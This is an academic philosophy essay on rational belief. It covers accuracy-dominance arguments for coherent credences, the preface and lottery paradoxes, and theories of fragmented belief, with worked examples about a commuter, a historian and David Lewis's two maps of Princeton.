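The accuracy argument does not rely on bets. If the train is late, a credence of 0.9 that it will be late is more accurate than a credence of 0.6. The Brier score measures how inaccurate a set of credences is, so lower scores are better. It counts a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the difference between each credence and the correct value, and adds up the squares.

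If the train is late, the commuter's first credence is out by 0.4 and her second by 0.6, so she scores 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If the train is on time, the errors swap and she scores 0.52 again. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case, so they are more accurate than hers, and she can work this out without knowing anything about the train. Philosophers say that the 0.5 pair accuracy-dominates hers. The argument then adds the principle from decision theory that it is irrational to choose an option when another is better in every possible case.

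A diagram shows why this holds for values other than 0.6. In a unit square, let the horizontal axis be the commuter's credence in lateness and the vertical axis her credence in punctuality. The truth is at (1, 0) if lateness occurs and at (0, 1) if punctuality does. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they lie on the diagonal between these corners. The Brier score is the squared distance from the commuter's point to the correct corner. If her point is off the diagonal, moving it perpendicularly onto the diagonal brings it nearer to both corners, by Pythagoras's theorem. From a point on the diagonal, no move brings her nearer to both, because moving along the diagonal takes her closer to one corner and further from the other, and stepping off it only adds distance.

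De Finetti had already proved that credences avoid a guaranteed betting loss if and only if they avoid being dominated under the Brier score. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, de Finetti thought of the score as a practical penalty, as if the forecaster were losing lottery tickets. The philosopher James Joyce gave the result its present use in 1998. He took the score to measure distance from the truth, so that incoherent credences represent the world less well even if nobody acts on them.

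The argument depends on how one measures inaccuracy. If the commuter added up her errors without squaring them, she would score 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 in either case. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would also score 1, so neither pair would dominate the other. But with unsquared errors, someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim should, oddly, expect to do best by being certain of it. Her expected error from a credence of x is 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x = 0.6 − 0.2x, which is smallest at x = 1. Under the Brier score, it is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is smallest at x = 0.6, the credence she already has.

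An accuracy measure is strictly proper if coherent people always expect their own credences to be the most accurate under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports that philosophers now most commonly assume measures of this kind. The dominance result holds for every strictly proper measure that is continuous and adds up scores claim by claim. A sceptic may doubt that a measure chosen because it suits coherent people can independently support coherence, and some philosophers have tried to answer this doubt by arguing for the Brier score on other grounds.

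### Why the arguments stop at credences

Both arguments would extend to full beliefs if full belief were the same as certainty. The cook from the first section would then pay £1 for a ticket on each of her three inconsistent beliefs. Each ticket would pay £1 if the belief were true, and at most two could pay out, so she would lose at least £1. But most people are less than certain of most of what they believe, and a ticket on such a belief has no obvious price.

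Full beliefs can be scored for accuracy, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a scheme, which Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst developed from earlier work by Carl Hempel, in which a person gains R points for each true belief, loses W points for each false one, and scores zero for suspending judgement. If W is greater than R, someone who believes two claims that cannot both be true scores at best R − W, which is less than zero. She would certainly do better to suspend judgement on both, and to this extent accuracy supports consistency.

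The argument fails for larger sets. Let R be 1 and W be 9, so that nine true beliefs make up for one false one. Suppose someone has eleven beliefs and knows that exactly one is false, but not which. If she keeps them all, she is certain to score 10 − 9 = 1, whereas suspending judgement on all of them would score 0. If she dropped one belief and it was true, she would score only 9 − 9 = 0. No other choice is better in every case. Her credences can still be coherent, at 10/11 for each claim. The lottery and preface paradoxes involve cases like this.

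Raising the penalty for error only means that the problem arises with a larger set of beliefs. With W at 99, it arises with 101. To rule out every inconsistent set this way, a person would have to treat errors as infinitely worse than truths are good, and then she could believe only what she is certain of, which is hardly anything. If her credence in a claim is p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W. This is positive only when p is greater than W/(R + W), a threshold that approaches 1 as W grows.

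### Whether coherence matters in itself

In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams asks why people should care about being logical, and whether the reason is a goal they already have, such as having true beliefs. He thinks Joyce's argument is a plausible way to explain the value of consistency. If he is right, people who care about accuracy already have a reason to care about coherence.

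The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that there is always a reason to be coherent. He thinks truth and evidence are what matter in forming beliefs, and coherent beliefs may be neither true nor supported by evidence. For example, if Ali believes he is Superman, concluding that he can fly fits that belief but brings him no closer to the truth. Kolodny also points out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people normally adopt a belief because the evidence supports it, not because it fits their other beliefs. Pursuing coherence for its own sake seems to him a kind of fetishism.

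Other philosophers have looked for a further good that coherence serves, such as governing one's own life or being intelligible to other people. These proposals tend to have one of two problems. It may be possible to have the good without being coherent, or it may be unclear that everyone has a reason to want it. According to the encyclopedia, nobody has yet shown that any proposal avoids both.

One way to side with Kolodny is to treat incoherence as a sign of some other fault. If two of a person's beliefs contradict each other, the evidence presumably fails to support at least one of them, and she ought to drop that one whether or not it conflicts with anything. Daniel Fogal and Alex Worsnip think this account is incomplete. They describe a baseball fan who overestimates her evidence and believes that the Orioles will win today. Her belief lacks support but is consistent with her other beliefs,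 so being unreasonable and being incoherent seem to be different faults.

The first section's example of credences of 0.61 in p and 0.40 in not-p, each of which the evidence permits, suggests the same thing from the other direction. The pair is faulty by the Brier score, because 0.605 and 0.395 would be more accurate whether or not p is true. The improvement is negligible, at 0.00005, but checking each credence against the evidence would never have revealed the fault. Kolodny's allies can reply that the evidence never permits more than one credence in a claim, though that is a strong position to take given how untidy most people's evidence is.

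On a weaker reading, the accuracy argument is compatible with much of Kolodny's complaint. It gives a reason against every incoherent state, because a better state is always available, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason for every coherent state. Suppose that a true belief scores 1, a false one −2, and suspending judgement 0. Someone who believes both that the train will be late and that it won't scores −1, so she would do better to suspend judgement. But if she makes her beliefs consistent by dropping the true one, she scores −2, which is worse than before. I think dominance by itself supports at most the claim that people ought to avoid being incoherent, and that some ways of avoiding it are worse than others.

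### Coming closer to coherence

Nobody's credences are fully coherent, and a bounded reasoner cannot make them so. If coherence brought benefits only when it was perfect, such a reasoner would have no reason to try to become more coherent. In her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), which builds on her work with Glauber De Bona, Julia Staffel argues that there is always a way to become less incoherent that brings some of the benefit at every step.

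This requires a measure of incoherence. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, favours one based on guaranteed betting losses, and a matching measure of the distance to the nearest coherent credences. Larger bets produce larger losses, so one common version divides the loss by the total stakes. The commuter loses 20p on two £1 tickets, which gives a score of 0.1. If she lowers both credences to 0.55, she loses 10p and the score falls to 0.05.

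Her accuracy improves too. Credences of 0.55 and 0.55 score 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505 whether or not the train is late, compared with 0.52 before. De Bona and Staffel proved that anyone who moves in a straight line towards the nearest coherent credences becomes more accurate in every possible case, even if she stops well short of them.

The standard rule for learning from new evidence is conditionalization. In Christensen's example, he is 70 per cent confident that there will be red wine at dinner, and 90 per cent confident on the condition that there are sausages. If he then learns only that there will be sausages, he should become 90 per cent confident of red wine. But De Bona and Staffel (2021) point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* that the rule is undefined for people whose credences are incoherent to begin with. They extend a betting argument for conditionalization to find a standard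 that such people's plans for learning could meet.

Babic (2020), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, suggests that imperfect reasoners might plausibly use Bayesian updating anyway, but finds that it can make them less coherent, depending on what they happen to observe. For example, suppose someone has credences of 0.9 in a claim and 0.3 in its negation, which add up to 1.20 instead of 1, and she applies Bayes's rule to each separately. If she sees evidence that is five times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, her credences become about 0.98 and 0.08, which add up to 1.06, so she is more coherent than before. If the evidence favours the negation just as strongly, they become about 0.64 and 0.68, which add up to 1.32, so she is less coherent. Babic concludes that comparisons of how rational two incoherent people are depend too much on luck.

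### Repairing one credence at a time

A person who notices that two of her credences clash will often change only one of them. The commuter might keep her credence of 0.6 in lateness and lower the other to 0.4. This makes her coherent, but not necessarily more accurate.

| Credence that the train will be late | Credence that it will not | Score if late | Score if on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
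| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

If the train is late, the one-sided repair greatly improves her score. If it is on time, she scores 0.72, which is worse than if she had stayed incoherent. Smaller repairs carry the same risk. Lowering her credences to 0.58 and 0.56 makes her less incoherent but worsens her score to 0.53 if the train is on time. From her starting point, slightly lowering both credences is certain to improve her score only if neither reduction is more than one and a half times the other.

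Sometimes, though, the right repair changes only one credence. Konek discusses an example from Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. He has a credence of 0.2 in heads but also 0.2 in tails, so he scores 0.68 either way. Every pair of credences that beats his however the coin lands, such as 0.5 and 0.5, has a credence in heads above 0.2, so adopting one would mean giving up the one figure he has right. Joshua should obviously keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. He would then score 1.28 if the coin landed heads and 0.08 if it landed tails, which averages 0.32 at the known chances.

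Easwaran and Fitelson thought such cases cast doubt on whether a concern for accuracy can accommodate the demands of evidence. Meacham reports that Joyce and Richard Pettigrew think it can. Joyce answers that, in Joshua's case, pointing out a better option need not mean recommending it. For example, someone can say that Churchill, in northern Manitoba, has better weather than Vostok, in Antarctica, in every season without recommending a holiday in Churchill.

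Konek adds that moving to 0.5 and 0.5 could make Joshua's decisions worse. Suppose he must choose between one option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and another that pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. With his credence of 0.2 in heads, he takes the second, which pays 4.6 on average. With a credence of 0.5, he would take the first, which pays only 3.8 on average, even though no bookmaker could then exploit him. Konek therefore thinks that Staffel should not use resistance to Dutch books as her measure of practical value, since a conspiracy theorist can be just as coherent as an excellent forecaster. Konek proposes using strictly proper scores instead to measure how well credences guide action. He shows that if these scores are similar enough to the scores for accuracy, some path towards coherence is certain to improve both accuracy and the guidance of action.

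So someone who changes only one of the two credences is judging that the other deserves more trust. Joshua has good grounds for that judgement because he knows the coin's bias. The commuter has the weather as evidence for one credence and a punctual month as evidence for the other. Unless she can tell which is the better guide, it is safer to adjust both credences.

Her other opinions may also depend on the credence she changes. Suppose she has a credence of 0.58 that the train will be late and she will miss her meeting, which is compatible with her 0.6 that it will be late. If she lowers the 0.6 to 0.5, along with her credence in punctuality, her total score still improves in every case, because the credence about the meeting contributes the same as before. But she is now more confident that the train will be late and she will miss her meeting than that it will be late at all, so she has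 to revise the 0.58 too, and perhaps other credences that depend on it.

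## Inconsistent beliefs that seem rational in the preface and lottery paradoxes

A person whose credences obey the laws of probability exactly can still have inconsistent full beliefs. Two puzzles from the 1960s suggest that this inconsistency need not be a fault. In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake. In the lottery paradox, a person believes of each ticket that it will lose and also believes that one ticket will win. Both people know that their beliefs cannot all be true, and it is hard to say what either should change.

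### The author who expects mistakes

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) starts from the custom of thanking colleagues in a preface and accepting the blame for any errors that remain. Some authors go further and state that there are errors. Makinson's example was R. L. Wilder's textbook on the foundations of mathematics, and he took such admissions to be sincere. His argument, applied to a historian who has written a book about canals, runs as follows.

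1. The historian has researched every claim in the book, and she rationally believes each one.
2. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, which she researched just as carefully. So she rationally believes that at least one claim in this book is false.
3. If at least one claim is false, the claims are not all true. So the beliefs in lines 1 and 2 are inconsistent.
4. She can see this for herself. So she rationally holds beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.

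Suppose the book makes 100 statistically independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The probability of at least one mistake is therefore about 0.63, so the author should expect one even though she has excellent grounds for each claim.

A longer book avoids the objection that 0.63 is too low for full belief in the preface. With 459 such claims, the probability of at least one mistake passes 0.99. Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, points out that 100 claims can be enough if they are not independent, because credences of 0.99 in each are then compatible with a credence as low as 0 that the whole book is true. For example, if no two of the claims could be false together, their 0.01 probabilities of being false would add up to 1, so exactly one would have to be false.

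Makinson tentatively suggested that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not. He admitted that this might be unwelcome, since it implies that she must change some of her beliefs to make the set rational. He didn't say which ones. Makinson (2012) later accepted, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, that keeping an inconsistent set of beliefs can be rational, and asked when it is.

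### A million tickets

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the lottery paradox at a meeting in 1959 and published it in a book in 1961. His later version has a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize.

1. One ticket will win.
2. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If high probability is ever enough for accepting a statement, it is enough here, so it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose.
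3. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket.
4. If it is rational to accept each of two statements, it is rational to accept their conjunction, the single statement that both are true.
5. Applying line 4 again and again, it is rational to accept that no ticket will win, which contradicts line 1.

Requiring a higher probability doesn't help, as *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) notes, because the same problem arises with a larger lottery.

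The beliefs in lines 1 to 3 are already inconsistent, though none is absurd on its own. Line 4, the conjunction rule, produces an explicit contradiction. Kyburg kept the beliefs and rejected the rule, joking that people who insist on it everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". Frank Ramsey had described something similar in 1929, writing that a person can be nearly certain of each of several claims and nearly certain that one of them is false, though she cannot assert all of this together without contradicting herself.

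### The case for leaving the beliefs alone

The best argument for the historian's beliefs is that every way of making them consistent seems to leave her worse off. She could drop the belief in the preface. But David Christensen argued in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004) that she would then have to think she had written a book without mistakes when other authors in her field had not, with no evidence that she was more careful than they were. She could drop claims from the book instead. To be 95 per cent confident that no mistakes remained, she could keep only five of the hundred, and she would have no good reason to prefer those five to the rest. Or she could refuse to believe anything that isn't certain, but Kyburg replied that this would leave people with almost no beliefs about the world.

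Richard Foley reached a similar conclusion from the Lockean thesis, which ties rational belief to rational confidence above some threshold. Confidence in each of two claims can be above the threshold while confidence in their conjunction is below it, so a rational person may believe both claims without believing the conjunction. Christensen concluded that logic constrains people through their credences, which must be coherent, and that there is no separate requirement for full beliefs to be consistent.

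People can give up the conjunction rule, as Kyburg does, and still reasonably combine beliefs in everyday reasoning. A boatman who believes that the lock closes at six and that the journey there takes two hours can still conclude that he must leave by four. Makinson uses a result that goes back to George Boole, which is that the improbability of a conjunction is never greater than the sum of the improbabilities of its parts. If the boatman has a credence of 0.99 in each premise, his credence that both are true must be at least 0.98. If his credence in each premise were 0.999 and the threshold for belief were 0.95, he could safely combine fifty of them. Makinson calls conjunction a "lossy" rule and compares it to compressing a digital image, which does little harm if the image starts sharp and isn't compressed too often.

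Giving up closure has other drawbacks. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* warns that conclusions may then depend too much on how someone words a problem. Suppose the historian needs a credence of 0.95 for full belief and has a credence of 0.96 in each of two independent claims. She believes both if she considers them separately, but if she joins them with "and", her credence is only about 0.92, so she doesn't believe the combined claim.

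*The Review Paradox*, a paper by the philosopher and logician Hannes Leitgeb, describes problems that appear over time. If the historian now confirms the first claim beyond doubt, her credence in the conjunction rises to 0.96 and she comes to believe it. Yet she has only learned something she already believed. Foley's side can answer that she did learn something, since she went from fairly sure to certain. That seems fair, but it uses her credences to explain a change that is puzzling if we look only at her full beliefs.

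### A weaker requirement than consistency

Someone who rejects consistency as a requirement on full belief can still accept other requirements. In *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)*, Fitelson says that philosophers who insist on consistency end up with implausible views about what evidence supports, and that those who reject all such requirements give up too early. He and Easwaran proposed a weaker requirement, based on the accuracy scores described in the previous section. In Easwaran's version, a person's beliefs are at fault if some other set of beliefs would score at least as well in every possible case and better in at least one.

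If a false belief is worse than a true belief is good, then by this standard it is irrational to believe both that the train will be late and that it won't, because suspending judgement on both would certainly be better.

Suppose someone believes of each ticket in an n-ticket lottery that it will lose, and also believes that one ticket will win. A true belief again scores 1 and a false one −9. Whichever ticket wins, exactly one of her n + 1 beliefs is false, so she scores n − 9. With a thousand tickets she scores 991, and no change to her beliefs is certain to raise her score.

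The proof that no other set of beliefs beats hers in every case uses probabilities as a tool. If each ticket has an equal chance of winning, believing a claim raises her average score only when the claim's probability is above 0.9. All of her beliefs have probabilities above 0.9, so no alternative has a higher average. A set that did better in every case would have a higher average, so no such set exists. The same proof works for the historian. Easwaran shows that anyone whose full beliefs match some coherent assignment of probabilities and a suitable threshold meets the requirement, provided that no possible case has a probability of zero.

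The requirement permits these beliefs in a large lottery but not in a small one. With nine tickets, for example, they score 9 − 9 = 0, while believing only that some ticket will win scores 1 whatever the result.

It also preserves some of ordinary logic. Suppose someone believes the canal opened in May 1777 but doesn't believe it opened in 1777. Swapping the first belief for the second could never lower her score, and would raise it if the canal opened in June 1777. So she should believe what follows from any one of her beliefs, but not always what follows from two of them together.

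Meeting the requirement is still not enough to be rational. Someone could decide on a whim that ticket 7 will win, and believe exactly what would be true if it did. Her beliefs would be consistent, and no others could do better if ticket 7 won, so she would meet the requirement. Easwaran allows that rationality may take more than meeting his requirement. The obvious addition is that beliefs should fit the evidence, which would rule out her beliefs but not the historian's.

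### Defending consistency

Conservatives, who hold that inconsistent beliefs are always unreasonable, have to find a fault in arguments that, as *The preface paradox, fallibility and probability* acknowledges, seem to prove them wrong. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) weakens the conservative position: a person can rationally have inconsistent beliefs, but not if she knows that they are inconsistent. On this view, the cook who never considered her three beliefs about eggs together can be rational, but the historian is not. The view is appealing because the historian knows that she believes something false. But she doesn't know which belief it is, and discovering the inconsistency gives her no new evidence against any particular claim about canals. Defenders of the view have to explain why she should still give up one of those claims.

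Another strategy is to change the rule for accepting probable claims. Keith Lehrer proposed accepting a claim only if it is more probable than every alternative. In a fair lottery all tickets have the same chance, so nobody has to believe that any particular ticket will lose. *Probabilistic Acceptance* objects that when the chances are unequal, the rule can permit the belief that a particular ticket will win, even if that is extremely improbable. In 1876 the logician John Venn had already considered a case in which one of many improbable outcomes is slightly more likely than the rest. He thought it clearly an error to believe that this outcome will occur just because it is the most likely.

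John Pollock held that the arguments about individual lottery tickets defeat one another, so nobody is justified in believing that any particular ticket will lose. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) explains that he could not say the same about the preface, because the historian would then no longer be justified in believing anything in her book. Pollock distinguished the cases because if ticket 1 loses, the chance that ticket 2 will win goes up slightly, whereas the truth of one claim about canals doesn't count against the next. He built this distinction into OSCAR, a computer program for reasoning with uncertain conclusions, which he describes in *Justification and Defeat*.

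But S. D. Goodwin and Eric Neufeld pointed out that many real lotteries don't work like Kyburg's. Suppose a million players each pick a number at random, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching the draw. Any given player will almost certainly lose, and the probability that nobody wins is about 0.00005. The paradox still arises, even though one player's loss has no effect on another's chances.

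Makinson thinks that suspending judgement about lottery tickets can have bad consequences, though it may seem harmless because many people would hesitate to say flatly that their own ticket will lose. In his example, a man's friend is spending far too much on tickets, and the man keeps quiet in the faint hope that one will win. If he had believed that the tickets would lose, he would have had a reason to speak up.

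### Whether the author believes only that her claims are probable

Perhaps the historian doesn't believe that the canal opened in 1777, only that it probably did. A hundred beliefs of the form "this claim is 99 per cent probable" are consistent with the belief that one of the claims is false, so the paradox disappears. Many Bayesians go further. They think of opinions as credences and regard talk of full belief as a rough description of high credence.

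This position is coherent, but it doesn't fit what most people seem to be doing when they form beliefs. The historian wrote that the canal opened in 1777, and she takes that date for granted when she plans her next chapter, without attaching a probability to it. If this isn't believing it, people believe very little of what they say. Easwaran's character Dr. Truthlove, who loves true beliefs and hates false ones, asks the Bayesians what credences are, why they should obey the laws of probability, and where the threshold for "belief" comes from. Easwaran instead treats beliefs as real and probabilities as a convenient summary of them, and his theory still permits the historian to have inconsistent beliefs.

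Jacquette (2008), in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, offers another version in terms of probability. An author judges that a book is probably free of errors, given all the checking, and also that it probably contains some, given that most books do. Jacquette states each judgement relative to its own evidence, so the two no longer conflict.

However, he concedes that the paradox returns if the author combines all her evidence into one judgement. A rational author surely should combine it, because she has to decide whether to print an errata slip. Jacquette's author also believes more than Makinson's. Makinson's author believes each claim, but his argument doesn't require her to believe that the whole book is free of errors, and if it contains a hundred claims, each with a probability of 0.99, she has good reason not to.

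### Leitgeb's stability theory

Leitgeb's stability theory is meant to keep consistency, the conjunction rule and a link between belief and high probability. Leitgeb proposes that a belief should stay probable when a person learns something compatible with it. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* defines a proposition X as stable if P(X | Y) > r for every proposition Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. Here P(X | Y) is the probability of X given Y, and r is a threshold of at least one half. The reasoner picks a stable proposition and believes everything that follows from it. She can therefore believe any conjunction of her beliefs, and they are consistent as long as the stable proposition could be true.

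In the fair lottery with r set to one half, "Ticket 7 will lose" is very probable but not stable. If the reasoner learned that the winner was either ticket 7 or ticket 8, ticket 7 could still lose, but the probability of that would fall to one half, which is not above the threshold. Every claim that rules out a ticket fails the same test, so she believes that one ticket will win and has no belief about which will lose. Mierzewski (2018) describes the rule as a formal solution to the lottery paradox, and it does solve the paradox for fair lotteries.

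The historian fares worse if she distinguishes every combination of true and false claims in her book. Her first claim has a probability of 0.99, but she might learn that either it is false or it is the only true claim in the book. This information is compatible with the claim being true, but given it, the claim is almost certainly false, so the claim isn't stable. Working through the other combinations leads to the absurd result that, apart from what she is certain of, the strongest thing she may believe about her hundred careful claims is that at least one is true.

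Leitgeb's solution is to let a person's beliefs depend on how she divides up the possibilities, which depends on the question she is considering. If the historian asks only whether her first claim is true, there are two possibilities, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and she may believe that it is. If she asks only how many mistakes the book contains, no mistakes and exactly one mistake each have a probability of about 0.37. "At most one mistake" is then stable, and she may believe it.

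Her beliefs are therefore consistent for any one question. But if her book is long enough, and she considers its claims one at a time and then asks whether it contains mistakes, her answers may be inconsistent when taken together. Leitgeb would say that she never holds them all in one context. Philosophers who think people keep their beliefs in separate fragments give a related answer to the preface paradox. On either view, the consistency requirement no longer covers everything a person would sincerely claim to believe.

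### Whether an ideal reasoner escapes the paradox

The historian's trouble comes from the number of claims in her book, not from a poor memory. If two independent claims each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that both are true is about 0.98, so a writer would look silly if she added to a two-sentence book that one of the sentences must be wrong. For a hundred such claims, the probability that all are true is about 0.37, even if she remembers every claim and all the evidence for it. An ideal reasoner who could keep a whole library in view would have the same trouble, and perfect logic would only make her better at working out these probabilities.

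The source of the mistakes matters. Wilder's book was about mathematics, and an ideal reasoner who wrote down only what she could prove from her axioms would have no reason to expect an error in the proofs. A historian depends on parish registers and company minutes, some of which are wrong, and she cannot work out which ones by logic alone. The lottery is an even clearer case, since reasoning cannot reveal the winning ticket.

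An ideal reasoner would also know if her beliefs were inconsistent, so the compromise in *Rational Belief in the Impossible* allows her no more inconsistency than the conservative position does. If the historian's beliefs would be rational for an ideal reasoner too, then she can rationally hold beliefs that she knows are inconsistent.

The conservative's best reply is that an ideal reasoner might have no full beliefs about uncertain matters. People round a credence of 0.99 up to a belief partly because they cannot keep track of thousands of numbers. A reasoner with unlimited memory could keep them all and never round up. She would escape the paradox, but only by having almost no beliefs that could be inconsistent, so she would be a poor model for the historian. The paradox still arises for an ideal reasoner who has full beliefs based on limited evidence, and whether she needs such beliefs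 depends on what they are for.

### When to leave a contradiction alone

If Kyburg's side is right, a person who detects that her beliefs are inconsistent should often do nothing. Makinson proposes two conditions for tolerating a known inconsistency: the smallest group of beliefs that cannot all be true is large, and removing the conflict would have serious drawbacks.

His first condition concerns the smallest such group, because a large body of beliefs can contain a small conflict. The historian's 101 beliefs, the hundred claims and the preface, are inconsistent only when taken together, so if she dropped any one, the rest could all be true. The cook's inconsistency involves only three beliefs, however many others she has.

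The size of a conflict matters because of the same arithmetic that underlies the lossy rule. If k beliefs cannot all be true, coherent credences in them must fall short of 1 by a total of at least 1, and so by an average of at least 1/k. With the cook's three beliefs, at least one credence must be two-thirds or lower. With 101 beliefs, the average can be as high as 0.99. So if full belief takes a credence of 0.95, a conflict among fewer than twenty beliefs means that at least one of them has too low a credence to be a full belief, and she has something to repair. A conflict among twenty or more doesn't prove this on its own.

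Makinson gives no such figure. He compares the problem to the ancient puzzle of how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, and thinks any exact limit would be partly a matter of convention. The figure of twenty depends on the choice of 0.95, which is just as conventional.

His second condition is that the historian should keep checking her sources for as long as the effort is bearable. To be 95 per cent confident that the whole book was free of mistakes, she would need to reduce the chance of error in each claim from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. That much checking is hardly worth the effort for a book about canals, but it may be for a table of drug doses.

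Tolerating the inconsistency also restricts how she can reason from her beliefs. If she used all of them as premises in one classical argument, she could derive any claim, however unrelated. She could avoid this by never combining them, but she would lose many useful conclusions. Makinson recommends combining only a few at a time, starting with the surest.

A reader may then write to tell her that page 12 dates the canal's opening to 1777, but page 80 describes a barge travelling its full length in 1775. This conflict involves only two or three beliefs, and a trip to the archive may settle it. Expecting some mistakes in the book does not justify leaving this one uncorrected.

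## Minds that keep their beliefs in compartments

The historian could have believed the claims on page 12 and page 80 for years, because nothing had made her think about both at once. Some philosophers think all human minds are like this, with beliefs divided into fragments that are each consistent and each guide only some of what a person thinks and does. This would explain how people manage with inconsistent beliefs, and some defenders of the view think a finite mind could hardly work any other way.

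### Two maps of one town

The American philosopher David Lewis used himself as an example in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. A street that close to east-west and a railway that close to north-south must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so his three beliefs could not all be true.

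*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) describes how someone with these beliefs might behave. If a stranger on Nassau Street asks him which way is north, he points across the street. On the train, he points along the track. To get from the street to the track, or back, he sets off at right angles to whichever one he is on.

Lewis explained his mistake by saying that his beliefs had broken into overlapping fragments. One contained his belief about the street, another contained his belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the street and railway were parallel. In effect he had two maps, one turned ninety degrees from the other.

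| Where he is | What he believes about directions | What follows if the two are parallel |
|---|---|---|
| On Nassau Street | The street runs east-west | The railway runs east-west |
| On the train | The railway runs north-south | The street runs north-south |

Each map was consistent, and he never used both at once. When he put them together, he changed his mind and concluded that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast-southwest.

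On Lewis's account, a person believes a claim if at least one of her fragments implies it. He was inclined to think that all of classical logic applies within a fragment, including explosion, which does no harm there because no fragment contains a contradiction. But inferences can fail when their premises come from different fragments. Lewis believed that the railway ran north-south and, using the other map, that it ran east-west, but he never believed that it did both. The conjunction rule, which Kyburg had rejected because small doubts add up, fails here even for someone with no doubts, because the two beliefs are never used together.

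Robert Stalnaker gave a similar account in *Inquiry* (1984), in which a person can be in several belief states at once and believes whatever any one of them implies. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, work out how the situation determines which information a person can use. They compare memory to a phone book, which is quick to use for finding a person's number but nearly useless for finding whose number it is, though it contains both answers. In one of their examples, Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H when someone asks him. But if someone asks how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H.

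Elga and Rayo use a table to describe a mind. Each row pairs a kind of situation with the information available in it, and a person in that situation should do whatever best serves her desires given that information. In their preferred version, each row contains credences. They also think such tables explain some moments of insight. Someone trying to think of an English word ending in "mt" may take a while to find "dreamt", although she has known how to spell it since childhood. On their account, when she finds it, old information becomes available for a new purpose, and she learns nothing new.

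A single set of beliefs, even one allowed to be inconsistent, would not show which beliefs guide a person in which tasks. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. Saying that she believes both that the culprit had a beard and that he didn't would describe her, but it would equally describe a witness who picks beardless men and helps draw bearded ones. A table with a row for each task distinguishes the two witnesses.

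The theory also covers people who merely fail to use what they know. A friend of Egan's was watching a film when a storm cut the power, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity, and felt foolish after flicking the switch.

### Why a finite mind would have compartments

Cherniak (1983) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* that such lapses come with having a usable memory. Psychologists at the time estimated that a person can keep about six items in mind at once. Everything else is in long-term memory, where it has almost no effect on what she does until she recalls it. To act sensibly, she must therefore recall the right beliefs at the right moment. She has too many to go through them all, and a random search would rarely find the ones she needs, so her memory has to group beliefs by subject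 and she has to search only the groups that look relevant.

Compartments greatly reduce the number of combinations a mind has to check. The cook's inconsistency involved three beliefs, so catching every conflict of that size would require checking every trio of beliefs. With 1,000 beliefs, there are 166,167,000 trios. If the mind divided those beliefs into ten compartments of 100 and checked only within each, it would check 1,617,000 trios, or about one in a hundred. If it filed its beliefs at random, it would also miss about 99 in every hundred of these conflicts, but if it filed related beliefs together, most of the conflicts should be among the trios it checks.

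A reasoner that keeps its beliefs in compartments will still miss some connections between them. Cherniak describes Smith, who knows that a flame can ignite petrol but holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith was looking for a source of light, so he didn't search his beliefs about causes of fire. Cherniak gives the same explanation for a delay in medicine. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds caused clear spots in their cultures, and that a clear spot meant bacteria weren't growing there. They seem to have kept the first fact with laboratory nuisances and the second with bacterial theory, and they didn't consider that moulds might release something that stopped bacteria.

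Cherniak concludes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality", though he doesn't claim that human memory is arranged in the best possible way. Compartments that are too small would separate too many related beliefs, and a mind divided into a few large compartments with hard walls would be more like several people than one.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak calculated what it would take to check all of a person's beliefs for consistency. The obvious method is a truth table, which has a row for every combination of truth and falsity of a set of basic claims. Beliefs built from those claims are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. Each new claim doubles the number of rows, so 138 claims need 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

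Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and he let it run for twenty billion years, then a common estimate of the age of the universe. If a proton is 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. Twenty billion years is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the computer could check about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows. That is enough to finish the table for 137 claims, but not for 138.

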